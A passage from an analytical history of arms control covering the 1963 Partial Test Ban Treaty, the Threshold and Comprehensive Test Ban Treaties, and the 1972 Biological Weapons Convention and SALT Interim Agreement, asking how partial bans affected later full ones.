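The treaty worked well as a way to reduce fallout. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, builds up in bones and teeth. Philip Farley, a former deputy director of the US arms control agency, wrote in Delcoigne's collection that the amount settling on the earth each year had fallen about tenfold since 1963. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a survey of baby teeth found half as much strontium-90 in children born in 1968 as in those born five years earlier.

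Some of that decline would have followed any pause after the enormous tests of 1961 and 1962. But Farley pointed out that a comparison with 1963 also understates the benefit, because continued testing would have raised the levels further.

France and China never signed the treaty, which both saw as superpower hypocrisy. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, rejected Kennedy's suggestion that American help might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. Kennedy had sought a test ban partly to restrain the Chinese nuclear programme, but China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

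Although France and China were outside the treaty, both ended up following its main rule. France had stopped testing in the atmosphere by 1975, and China stopped in 1980. This is good evidence of a norm against atmospheric tests, but it isn't conclusive, because both had also learned to test underground. Barnaby had predicted in 1973 that protests might push them to test underground without persuading them to join the treaty.

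The treaty may also have helped lead to rules on other subjects. Barnaby doubted that, without the partial ban, states would have negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Did the treaty weaken the demand for a full ban?

The pressure relief argument starts with fallout, which gave people a personal reason to object to nuclear weapons. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk. Groups such as the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and later Women Strike for Peace campaigned against the danger. In late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on testing, according to Boyer.

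Eisenhower told weapons scientists that the United States was "up against an extremely difficult world opinion situation" (Wittner, 2023, *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*). Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that the two campaign groups and the chemist Linus Pauling had persuaded the president to support the treaty, and did not credit arms control officials (Arms Control Association, *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*). A week before the Moscow talks, Harris reported broad but wary public approval of a test ban (Harris, 1963, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*).

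After the treaty ended most fallout, public interest in nuclear weapons fell sharply in the United States. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only twenty-five turned up. Boyer found that Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was one of the first people to notice the change. In January 1964 he wrote that the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of better relations with Moscow had turned public attention elsewhere.

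People who took part in the talks or studied them later describe weaker pressure for further arms control after the treaty. Sir Michael Wright, a British delegate in Geneva, wrote in Delcoigne's collection of "a slackening of the major impulse" towards international control of weapons. The National Academies conclude that the treaty reduced both domestic and international pressure for a full ban. Wittner, a historian of the protest movement, agrees that pressure declined once fallout was no longer a major public concern.

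The Joint Chiefs had expected something close to this effect, which Kimball and Boese call unexpected. Their most serious reservation about the treaty was that "a euphoria in the West" would make people less willing to pay for defence. The euphoria came, but the campaign for disarmament lost strength instead, while work on new weapons went ahead quickly.

American interest almost certainly fell, but it is much less certain that the treaty was the main cause. The poll compares 1959 with 1965, and its question was about war, not testing. Between those years, the Cuban crisis began and ended, relations with Moscow improved, and American troops went to fight in Vietnam. Boyer suggests several other causes, including enthusiasm for nuclear power and a debate about strategy so technical that ordinary citizens could not follow it. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from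 Nuclear War* adds that campaigners were exhausted and that many moved into the movement against the Vietnam War. Before 1963, SANE had already run into trouble when a senator alleged that communists had infiltrated it. The treaty only accelerated its loss of members, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

The protest marches also fit the argument poorly. About 200,000 people joined Easter marches against nuclear weapons in thirteen countries in 1962. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013) reports that the number had reached half a million in twenty countries by 1964. It attributes the movement's near disappearance to the politics and culture of the late 1960s. If relief over fallout had been enough to end the protests, the marches should have been shrinking by 1964.

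Later protests offer better evidence that the treaty relieved pressure for a full ban. In 1973 Barnaby described a growing international campaign against the atmospheric tests of France and China. Those tests made up only 43 of the 437 explosions since the treaty, and nearly all the others were underground tests by the superpowers. Exhaustion or distraction by Vietnam should have dulled protest against both kinds of test, but people evidently still campaigned against the ones that produced fallout. The treaty had also made atmospheric tests look illegitimate, which may explain part of the difference. The treaty probably did weaken the demand for a full ban, though nobody can say by how much.

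### Could holding out have won a full ban?

Weaker demand for a full ban delayed it only if stronger demand could have produced one. The best reply to the view that the partial treaty held back a full ban is that the dispute over inspections had already blocked one, so the alternative to the partial treaty was no treaty.

A lot of evidence supports this. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections before Harriman arrived. Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, recalled that he telephoned Soviet geophysicists he and his colleagues knew in Moscow and got no answer, a sign that the Soviets had no plans to discuss underground tests. The Joint Chiefs had concluded in June that a full ban without a minimum explosion size or adequate inspections would endanger national security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. Goodby and most of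 his colleagues doubted that the Senate would ratify a full ban with only three inspections.

Agreement on the number of inspections would not have settled everything. The two sides still disagreed about what inspectors could do once they arrived and how many automatic seismic stations each country would host. The US government had not decided what to do about nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The National Academies find it difficult to judge whether the negotiators could have resolved the details of inspection, but think the Americans would have had to simplify their procedures and the Soviets would have had to allow much more access.

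The case for holding out is that the gap between the two sides' offers had shrunk from about 17 inspections in 1960 to about 4 in 1963. Some participants thought five was the logical compromise, but according to the National Academies, neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy feared the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, while Khrushchev told visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering three. New American research was also showing that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the US government had believed, which weakened the argument for many inspections.

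But public pressure was already intense in the months after the Cuban crisis, when Khrushchev went from accepting three inspections to accepting none. Another year of the same pressure would probably not have moved him the other way. By waiting, the campaigners would also have lost the two leaders they had influenced, since Kennedy was killed in November 1963 and Khrushchev fell from power the following October.

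Some of the relief might have come without a treaty. Kennedy had already stopped atmospheric tests on condition that others did the same, and in May a group of 34 senators had proposed a resolution for a unilateral halt if Moscow refused a partial ban. If the Soviets had reciprocated informally, fallout would have dropped, but public interest might have dropped too, leaving no binding rule.

A negotiator in July 1963 had good reasons to accept the partial ban, since it would prevent real harm at once and a full ban was unlikely soon.

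A somewhat wider partial ban might have been possible. In December 1959 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, considered also banning underground tests above about 100 or 150 kilotons. The following February the United States proposed a limit of about 20 kilotons, which it thought it could monitor adequately with some inspections. A higher limit would probably have needed fewer inspections or none, and the ban the Chiefs objected to in June had no minimum size. Such a limit would have left less room for testing to move underground. This is speculative, because Moscow had accepted the 1960 limit only with a moratorium on smaller tests, and there is little sign that Harriman pursued the idea there.

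The reading of the treaty as a ceiling is more persuasive for the years after 1963. By 1973, methods of detecting underground tests had improved so much that Barnaby no longer saw verification as a serious political barrier to a full ban. Yet the three governments, which had promised in the treaty to keep seeking a full ban, had held no substantial negotiations on underground tests in the decade since.

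## How the partial ban became a comprehensive one after 33 years

The three governments promised in the 1963 treaty to seek a full ban. In the preamble, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1964), they declare that they seek "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and are "determined to continue negotiations to this end". Article I leaves underground tests legal, but "without prejudice to the conclusion of a treaty" banning them too.

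None of this required any government to negotiate a full ban. A preamble states aims and helps lawyers interpret the articles, but it rarely creates duties by itself. The wording in Article I only prevented a government from arguing that the treaty had settled its right to test underground. The treaty set no deadline for a full ban, and because it had no end date, its members never had to meet to renew it.

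Article II was more useful to states that wanted a full ban, because even small states could use it to force a debate. Any party could propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties asked for a conference, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had to call one. An amendment needed the votes of a majority of all parties, including those three, so any of them could veto it.

Negotiators recalled the 1963 promise in the preamble of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike that promise, the treaty had a timetable. Its members met every five years to review it, and in 1995 they had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons used the reviews to complain about testing, but Johnson (2009) found in *Unfinished Business* that the complaints had little effect until the 1995 decision was near.

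### A limit of 150 kilotons

By 1974 the Soviet Union was again pressing for a full ban and the United States was resisting. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation that year, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the United States resisted because it doubted that a ban could be verified and that the stockpile would stay reliable without tests. Ifft adds that the Soviet position earned Moscow good publicity. The Soviet government risked little by demanding a ban that Washington was sure to refuse, though its concessions later in the decade suggest that it was at least partly sincere.

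In March 1974 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in principle to limit the size of tests instead. Delegations in Moscow wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) in about five weeks but left the size limit blank.

Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* how the leaders chose the yield limit. Soviet weapons officials first wanted a quota that included one or two explosions above a megaton, but the diplomats thought this would be hard to defend in public and would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would allow. The American military wanted 600 kilotons, according to a former deputy of Kissinger's whose account Timerbaev wrote in his diary ten years later. Kissinger thought that was too high and agreed on 200 with Gromyko, but then changed his mind and had President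 Nixon propose 150 at the July summit. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, went into another room with two colleagues and came back to accept, while Gromyko was still arguing for 200.

If this second-hand account is right, the figure was a political compromise with no particular technical basis. But practical concerns favoured a limit somewhere in that range, because large explosions in Nevada shook buildings in Las Vegas and a multi-megaton test in Alaska in 1971 had caused an uproar.

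The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft considers it a real constraint, because from 1972 to 1976 the Soviet Union held at least 24 tests reported to exceed it and the United States at least 13. But Timerbaev thinks both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads by the early 1970s and had much less need for such tests. The treaty also gave them almost two years, until 31 March 1976, to hold any they still wanted. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes behaviour. By that standard, the TTBT was probably shallower than the test counts suggest.

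The Swedish disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal, whom Johnson quotes, called the treaty a "disgraceful conspiracy between the two superpowers" that gave the public an image of restraint while stifling efforts towards a full ban. John Edmonds, who later led a British delegation in test ban talks, thought it put no serious limit on weapons development. Banning only tests above 150 kilotons also implied that smaller ones were acceptable, and those were mostly what weapon designers still wanted.

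The treaty addressed this objection by obliging both sides to keep their tests to a minimum and to continue negotiating towards an end to all underground weapons tests, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The commitment to keep negotiating was firmer than the one from 1963 because it was in an article, not just the preamble. But nobody defined the minimum. In *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), the White House accepted that it had to keep negotiating but considered two critical questions unresolved.

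The TTBT had little support in Washington. Supporters of a full ban saw it as a diversion, while supporters of testing feared it would gradually lead to a full ban. Ifft thinks both groups turned out to be partly right.

### How the two sides learned to measure each other's tests

To police a full ban, a government only has to establish that a nuclear explosion took place. To police a threshold, it also has to know how large the explosion was. Seismologists estimate this from the magnitude of the tremor, using a formula of this kind:

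Magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The value of a depends partly on the rock. Hard rock at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada, so the same bomb produced a stronger signal there. Suppose b is 0.75 and the hard rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 250.

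Those numbers are illustrative, but the error did occur. British seismologists accounted for the rock better than their American colleagues and got lower estimates of Soviet yields. The "yield wars", as Ifft calls them, went on for years before specialists accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

In the meantime, officials leaked claims of Soviet cheating to conservative American columnists. Scientists could not refute the claims, because the same data supported estimates above and below 150 kilotons. Under the treaty, the two sides were to exchange details about the rock and the yields of past tests, which would have narrowed the range of estimates. But they were to do so only when they ratified the treaty, and the accusations helped to prevent ratification.

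From 1976 both governments kept to the limit voluntarily. They sent each other quiet enquiries about suspicious tests, 13 from Washington and 8 from Moscow by the spring of 1985, according to Timerbaev. They had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing and pressed the United States to do the same. In 1986 President Reagan offered to negotiate on a programme for "limiting and ultimately ending nuclear testing" if Gorbachev first helped to fix the verification of the TTBT and of a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Gorbachev agreed, but he resumed testing in February 1987 after the United States refused to stop.

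The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had already arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for private scientists to place seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries, despite opposition from the Reagan administration. The scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons for comparison. After 14 months they had shown that stations in the region could detect even a muffled one-kiloton explosion and could tell explosions from earthquakes.

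The two governments tested a different method, CORRTEX, which measures yield from close by. The visiting team runs a cable down a second hole near the one that holds the bomb. As the shock wave moves towards the surface, it crushes the cable, and instruments record the wave's speed. Very near a nuclear explosion, that speed depends on the yield, so the method is more accurate than distant seismographs.

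On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. According to the leader of the Soviet team, the Nevada explosion reached 180 kilotons, well above the limit the Americans had accused Moscow of breaking. Timerbaev says that the Americans were very upset and asked the Soviet side not to mention the result publicly.

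New protocols allowed each side to take such measurements at tests above 50 kilotons and to inspect tests above 35 kilotons. The TTBT entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

### Was verification the real obstacle?

Johnson thinks opponents of a test ban used verification to block it. She coordinated Greenpeace's test ban campaign from 1988 to 1992, so she was not neutral, but much of the record supports her.

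In 1977 President Carter opened talks on a full test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain. Moscow soon offered to suspend peaceful nuclear explosions and moved closer to the Western position on inspections. The American weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs argued that nobody could detect very small Soviet tests, and the laboratories added that they needed occasional tests to keep the stockpile safe and reliable. Carter tried to satisfy them by shortening the proposed ban to five years and then to three, and allowing tiny explosions. His compromise pleased nobody, and Reagan formally withdrew from the talks in 1982.

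The outcome of the 1986 bargain is better evidence of American motives. The two sides solved the verification problem Reagan had named, but American policy did not soften, which suggests that verification was not the main obstacle. In September 1990, three months after the new protocols were ready, the United States let a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty collapse rather than commit to negotiating a full ban. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that a test moratorium restricted the tests needed for "a safe and reliable nuclear deterrent", and no longer relied on the danger of Soviet cheating.

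Measuring a 100-kiloton explosion at a known place and time does not prove that anyone can find a secret one of a few hundred tons, and very small tests are still hard to detect today. But that difficulty can't explain why the United States rejected every kind of full ban for so long, because it could have proposed a much lower threshold once it trusted the instruments. Verification was probably a serious obstacle in 1963, but by the 1980s it was mainly an excuse for delay by people who wanted to keep testing.

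The work on verification still helped the full ban. Members of Congress who had no strong view on testing could not easily dismiss a warning about Soviet cheating. After the joint experiments, the laboratories had to rely more on arguments about reliability, which Johnson considers less effective because they looked more political. Timerbaev adds that some elements of the TTBT's verification system went into the full ban. The Soviet Union had also grown used to foreign inspectors on its soil, which Khrushchev had refused to allow in 1963.

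### The 1991 amendment conference

In August 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed an amendment under Article II of the PTBT that would have made the ban comprehensive by extending it to underground tests. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, had persuaded the six to act. It then spent about two years gathering support from a third of the treaty's parties, which obliged the American, Soviet and British governments to call a conference.

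The parties met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, according to the United Nations' *Amendment Conference of the States Parties* (1991). The United States and Britain had made clear that they would block the amendment, so its supporters did not win a full ban. The supporters proposed instead that the conference's president, the Indonesian diplomat Ali Alatas, should keep the question open and might call the parties together again. No government could veto this procedural decision, and it passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions and only the United States and Britain against.

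The conference got little press coverage because the Gulf War was about to start. Johnson credits it with giving Alatas and other non-aligned diplomats leverage that they used for several years, since they could threaten to reconvene it. Campaigners also brought a draft verification system and new evidence that a full ban was feasible, which diplomats later used against sceptics.

These achievements were modest, and the conference did not change the policy of the two governments that voted no. But it showed that an amendment procedure can let weaker states act on a promise that stronger ones have neglected. Without Article II, they would have needed the three governments' permission even to hold the meeting.

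### What stopped the testing

The end of the Cold War made a full ban much easier to reach, because the two largest nuclear powers had less use for new warheads. But it doesn't explain the timing by itself, since in 1992 the Bush administration still opposed a ban and Britain planned at least three more tests for its new Trident warhead.

Protest brought testing back to public attention. In February 1989 two underground explosions near Semipalatinsk released unexpected amounts of radioactive material. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov denounced them on television and called for a march, and tens of thousands came. His Nevada–Semipalatinsk Movement combined fear of radiation with Kazakh nationalism as Moscow was losing control of the Soviet republics. According to Johnson, many credit the movement with forcing the Soviet government to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for that year.

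Greenpeace campaigners similarly measured radioactivity at the Soviet test site in the Arctic and collected samples near the French one in the Pacific. This fits the view that the 1963 treaty had relieved public pressure by moving tests out of sight. Large protests resumed when radioactive leaks gave people the same reason to object as fallout had in the 1950s.

One country's halt then helped bring about the next. Gorbachev announced a new moratorium in October 1991. In March 1992 the French Greens, who wanted a test ban, won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections, and President Mitterrand suspended French tests on 8 April. He may have expected to resume them soon, since he could blame the other powers if they kept testing.

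The French decision helped Senator Mark Hatfield find 53 co-sponsors for a moratorium on American tests. He and his allies attached it as an amendment to a bill that funded energy and water projects. The Senate passed the amendment by 55 votes to 40 and the House by 224 to 151. Bush called the measure "highly objectionable" but had to accept or reject the bill as a whole. The bill funded projects in several states that mattered in the coming election, including Texas, and he signed it on 2 October 1992. The law stopped American tests for nine months and required the government to seek a full ban by September 1996. It also stopped British tests, because Britain used the Nevada site.

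Supporters of testing tried to end the moratorium under President Clinton, but he extended it in July 1993 after an internal fight. One argument for keeping it was that new tests might endanger the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Negotiators had written an expiry date into that treaty in 1968, and the date therefore gave states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power that they had never had under the PTBT, which was of unlimited duration.

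The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, began negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) in January 1994. The talks ended without consensus in August 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Supporters bypassed India's objections by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same route if the CCW stays blocked.

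It is unclear how much the partial ban (PTBT) contributed to the comprehensive one (CTBT). In the CTBT's preamble, published by the Acronym Institute, the parties note the aspirations expressed in 1963. Clinton signed the treaty with the pen Kennedy had used, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. These tributes are weak evidence that the partial ban led to the full one. India's prime minister had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954, so the demand for a full ban did not depend on the PTBT. France had never joined the PTBT, and its moratorium probably did more for the CTBT than the amendment conference did.

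The 1963 promise gave campaigners a legal argument and a way to force a meeting, but leaking test sites, elections and a spending bill seem to have done far more to stop the explosions. If the partial ban helped bring about the comprehensive one, its contribution was fairly small and has to be weighed against the public pressure it relieved.

### The treaty in late 2026

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it has never entered into force. Its drafters required all 44 states on a list to ratify it, which gives each one a veto. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China, which never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In September 2026, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* reported that a 179th state had recently ratified.

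The American refusal to ratify the treaty dates from October 1999, when the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Clinton had offered safeguards much like those the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963, but they did not win over enough sceptics, as the earlier ones had. The laboratories would get a research programme costing $4.5 billion a year to replace underground tests. Their directors supported the treaty on those terms but called the programme "uncharted waters", according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

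| Treaty | What it bans | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| PTBT (1963) | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | In force, without France and China |
| TTBT (1974) | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | In force between the United States and Russia |
| CTBT (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Not in force |

Governments have largely obeyed the CTBT anyway. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and none of them had signed the treaty. The last of these tests was North Korea's in 2017. The treaty's monitoring stations already work better than the negotiators expected, as Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in October 2026. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

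That gap matters because the United States has accused China of a very small test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site, and the seismic data are inconclusive. The United States has also accused Russia, and both countries deny testing, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. In late 2025 President Trump ordered his defence department to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the energy department is responsible for such tests and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. By September 2026 his administration had taken no active steps to resume explosive testing, although Kimball believed it was still exploring its options.

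Some officials have returned to the approach of 1988. In 2023 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency proposed that American, Russian and Chinese observers take radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a chain reaction. In October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for mutual visits with China.

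If testing resumed, the narrow treaties would matter again. Ifft argues that a state that has signed the CTBT must not undermine its purpose, but that duty is weaker than those imposed by a treaty in force. The PTBT and TTBT would still require the United States and Russia to test underground and stay below 150 kilotons. China is bound by neither treaty and would have no such limits.

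## Treaties of 1972 that promised a sequel: biological weapons and strategic missiles

In the spring of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that each dealt with part of a problem and promised talks about the rest. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 10 April banned germ weapons and toxins but not chemical weapons. The Interim Agreement of 26 May, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both agreements put the promise in an article, whereas the 1963 test ban had put its promise only in the preamble.

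### What a continuation clause can do

A continuation clause obliges governments to negotiate but not to agree. In Article IX of the BWC, each party undertakes to "continue negotiations in good faith" toward an early ban on chemical weapons. A government that refused to attend talks would probably break that promise, but one that attended, made proposals and rejected everyone else's probably would not, because governments can disagree about terms in good faith.

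Any party to the BWC can invoke the clause. Under Article V of the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a party can ask the others for consultations. Article XII provides for a conference five years after the treaty takes effect, or sooner if a majority wants one, to check, among other things, whether the parties are keeping their promise about chemical weapons. A party can also complain of a breach to the UN Security Council, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each had a veto there. A small state could therefore embarrass a large one that was stalling, but could not force it to sign anything.

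The Interim Agreement had only two parties, which promised to "continue active negotiations" on offensive weapons, according to NTI's *SALT I*. They also agreed that its limits would not prejudice the terms of later ones, so neither could treat the 1972 numbers as a precedent. The agreement would expire after five years unless they replaced it earlier. An expiry date can put pressure on negotiators, but only if both sides want to keep the limits.

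### Separating germs from gas

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. Some 40 states joined with reservations, mostly to keep the right to retaliate in kind, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. For years, diplomats discussed the two kinds of weapon together without reaching agreement. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and in July 1969 it presented a draft treaty. The government told Parliament that this was a "significant step towards the complete elimination" of both kinds, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

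The United States supported the British approach because it thought a ban on chemical weapons would take much longer to negotiate. Armies had used gas in modern war, and many states kept it to deter others from using it against them. American diplomats argued that these states would want reliable assurance that nobody else was making gas, and that a ban on germ weapons should not wait for that.

The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, and many non-aligned states agreed. The Soviet delegate warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. SIPRI's *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), which appeared just before the negotiations ended, sets out the fuller objection that, because the two kinds of weapon had shared a single taboo, a ban on only one might seem to condone the other. SIPRI also compared a separate biological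 treaty to recent "cosmetic" treaties, which gave the public the impression of progress by forbidding things that militaries hardly wanted to do, such as placing nuclear weapons on the seabed.

SIPRI also worried about timing. Accidents, protests by scientists and the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had caused a wave of public concern, which SIPRI thought was near its peak. It urged governments to act on both kinds of weapon before the concern passed. This is essentially the pressure relief argument, although SIPRI expected concern to fade with or without a treaty. It also considered the biological treaty more valuable than its "cosmetic" predecessors, because it might persuade secret owners of germ weapons to disarm and would prevent the development of new ones.

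On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally and ordered plans for the disposal of American stocks. He also renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. After that, the United States would give up very little by joining a biological treaty. Kissinger (1971) told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted.

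The Soviet government dropped its objection on 30 March 1971 and presented its own draft on biological weapons alone. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* suggests that Moscow did so partly because it expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon, which it did in 1975. Many states still feared that no chemical treaty would follow, and UNIDIR attributes the strong promises in the text to this fear. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the treaty might weaken the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, and China later called the treaty a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons.

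Governments probably could not have agreed a joint treaty on biological and chemical weapons in 1971. The Soviet Union rejected the compulsory on-site inspections that Western governments demanded. In August 1970 the American delegate said his government did not know what would count as adequate verification of a chemical ban. SIPRI concluded that the United States was not ready for a chemical ban. UNIDIR is somewhat sceptical of the official arguments about verification, because military officers saw some value in chemical weapons and did not want to lose them. Without a joint treaty, refusing the biological one would have left both kinds of weapon legal to own.

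### The long road to a chemical ban

Governments kept negotiating, as Article IX required. The Soviet bloc presented a draft chemical treaty in 1972, Japan in 1974 and Britain in 1976. The Soviet bloc modelled its draft on the BWC, with almost no provision for international inspection, so most Western countries found it unacceptable. The BWC had given Moscow a convenient model, but it did not suit chemical weapons, which were a harder problem.

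Japan wanted to divide the problem again, with a draft that let states exempt some chemicals until inspection methods improved. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which held their own talks from 1976 to 1980, agreed that a treaty should cover all chemical weapons. According to UNIDIR, this seemed to end interest in a partial ban. The two states with the most chemical weapons had thus declined to start with a partial ban on them, although the eventual chemical treaty did follow a narrow one on biological weapons.

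They continued to disagree about inspections. In 1982 Moscow accepted regular inspections of the destruction of stockpiles. In April 1984 the United States proposed that any party could request an inspection of another's government facilities, with 48 hours' notice and no right of refusal. The Soviet bloc strongly criticised the proposal and changed its position only in the second half of the decade, mainly in 1987.

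Meanwhile Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran. In March 1984 UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks on Iranian troops, and four years later an Iraqi chemical attack killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. These attacks made the talks more urgent, since they showed that a regional power could produce gas and use it on a large scale. But progress on inspections had begun before the large Iraqi attacks. The Soviet Union made its first important concession in 1982, and the United States presented an outline of its draft treaty in February 1983.

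The end of the Cold War probably mattered more. Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors at chemical and nuclear sites in the same years, and the superpowers had less use for gas against each other. In May 1991, after a war in which American troops had prepared for Iraqi gas attacks, President George H. W. Bush dropped his demand to keep a small chemical stockpile until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature on 13 January 1993, almost 21 years after the BWC, and took effect in April 1997. SIPRI (1997) called it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated.

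Article IX can't explain that timing, because its wording was the same in 1975, when little was happening, as in 1987. Chemical weapons had been on the Geneva agenda since 1968, before the clause existed. The clause probably made the subject harder to drop when relations were bad, and the review conferences of 1980 and 1986 gave other states regular occasions to complain. These effects were modest, and the talks might well have continued without the clause.

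The Soviet warning of 1969 did not obviously come true. The United States stopped making chemical weapons that year and did not resume until 1987, so the biological weapons treaty evidently did not shift American spending to chemical weapons. The Soviet Union, however, kept producing them.

### A ban without inspectors

Negotiators reached early agreement on the BWC partly by leaving out verification. Explaining the American reasoning to Nixon, Kissinger said that effective inspections would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive", for Americans as well as Soviets, and that biological weapons had doubtful military value, so a complaints procedure would be enough.

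The Soviet government evidently saw more value in biological weapons. It ran a very large secret programme while party to the treaty, and *Biological Weapons Convention* cites evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991. According to The Trench's *Introduction to Historical Notes, Issue #3*, several states regretted the treaty's lack of verification as soon as negotiations closed in September 1971.

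Article IX of the biological treaty promised talks on chemical weapons but not on adding inspections, which the treaty lacked. In September 1994 the parties agreed to negotiate a binding instrument to strengthen the treaty (Dando and Whitby, 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). The talks failed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft, and the biological treaty still has no inspectors, unlike the chemical one.

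If diplomats had kept biological and chemical weapons together, the inspections that Moscow accepted in the late 1980s might have covered both, or the diplomats might have failed to agree on anything. Inspecting for biological weapons is harder in some ways than inspecting for chemical ones, because a small laboratory that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and drug companies have commercial secrets to protect.

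### A freeze on launchers

A launcher is a silo or submarine tube that fires one missile at a time. The Interim Agreement limited the United States to 1,054 launchers for land-based missiles and 656 for submarine missiles. The Soviet Union could have about 1,600 on land and up to 950 at sea, if it dismantled older launchers as it built new submarines. The Soviet limits were higher because the Soviet Union was still building launchers, and because the United States had more long-range bombers and bases closer to its rival.

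The freeze was easy for the United States to accept. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, says that at the start of the talks the country had no active programme for submarine missiles apart from new warheads, and could not launch its next type of submarine before about 1978. The Soviet Union gave up more, at least on paper. It was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had more than 80 modern ones within five years, but the agreement limited it to 62. According to the notes, the Soviets may never have intended to increase their number of land-based missiles.

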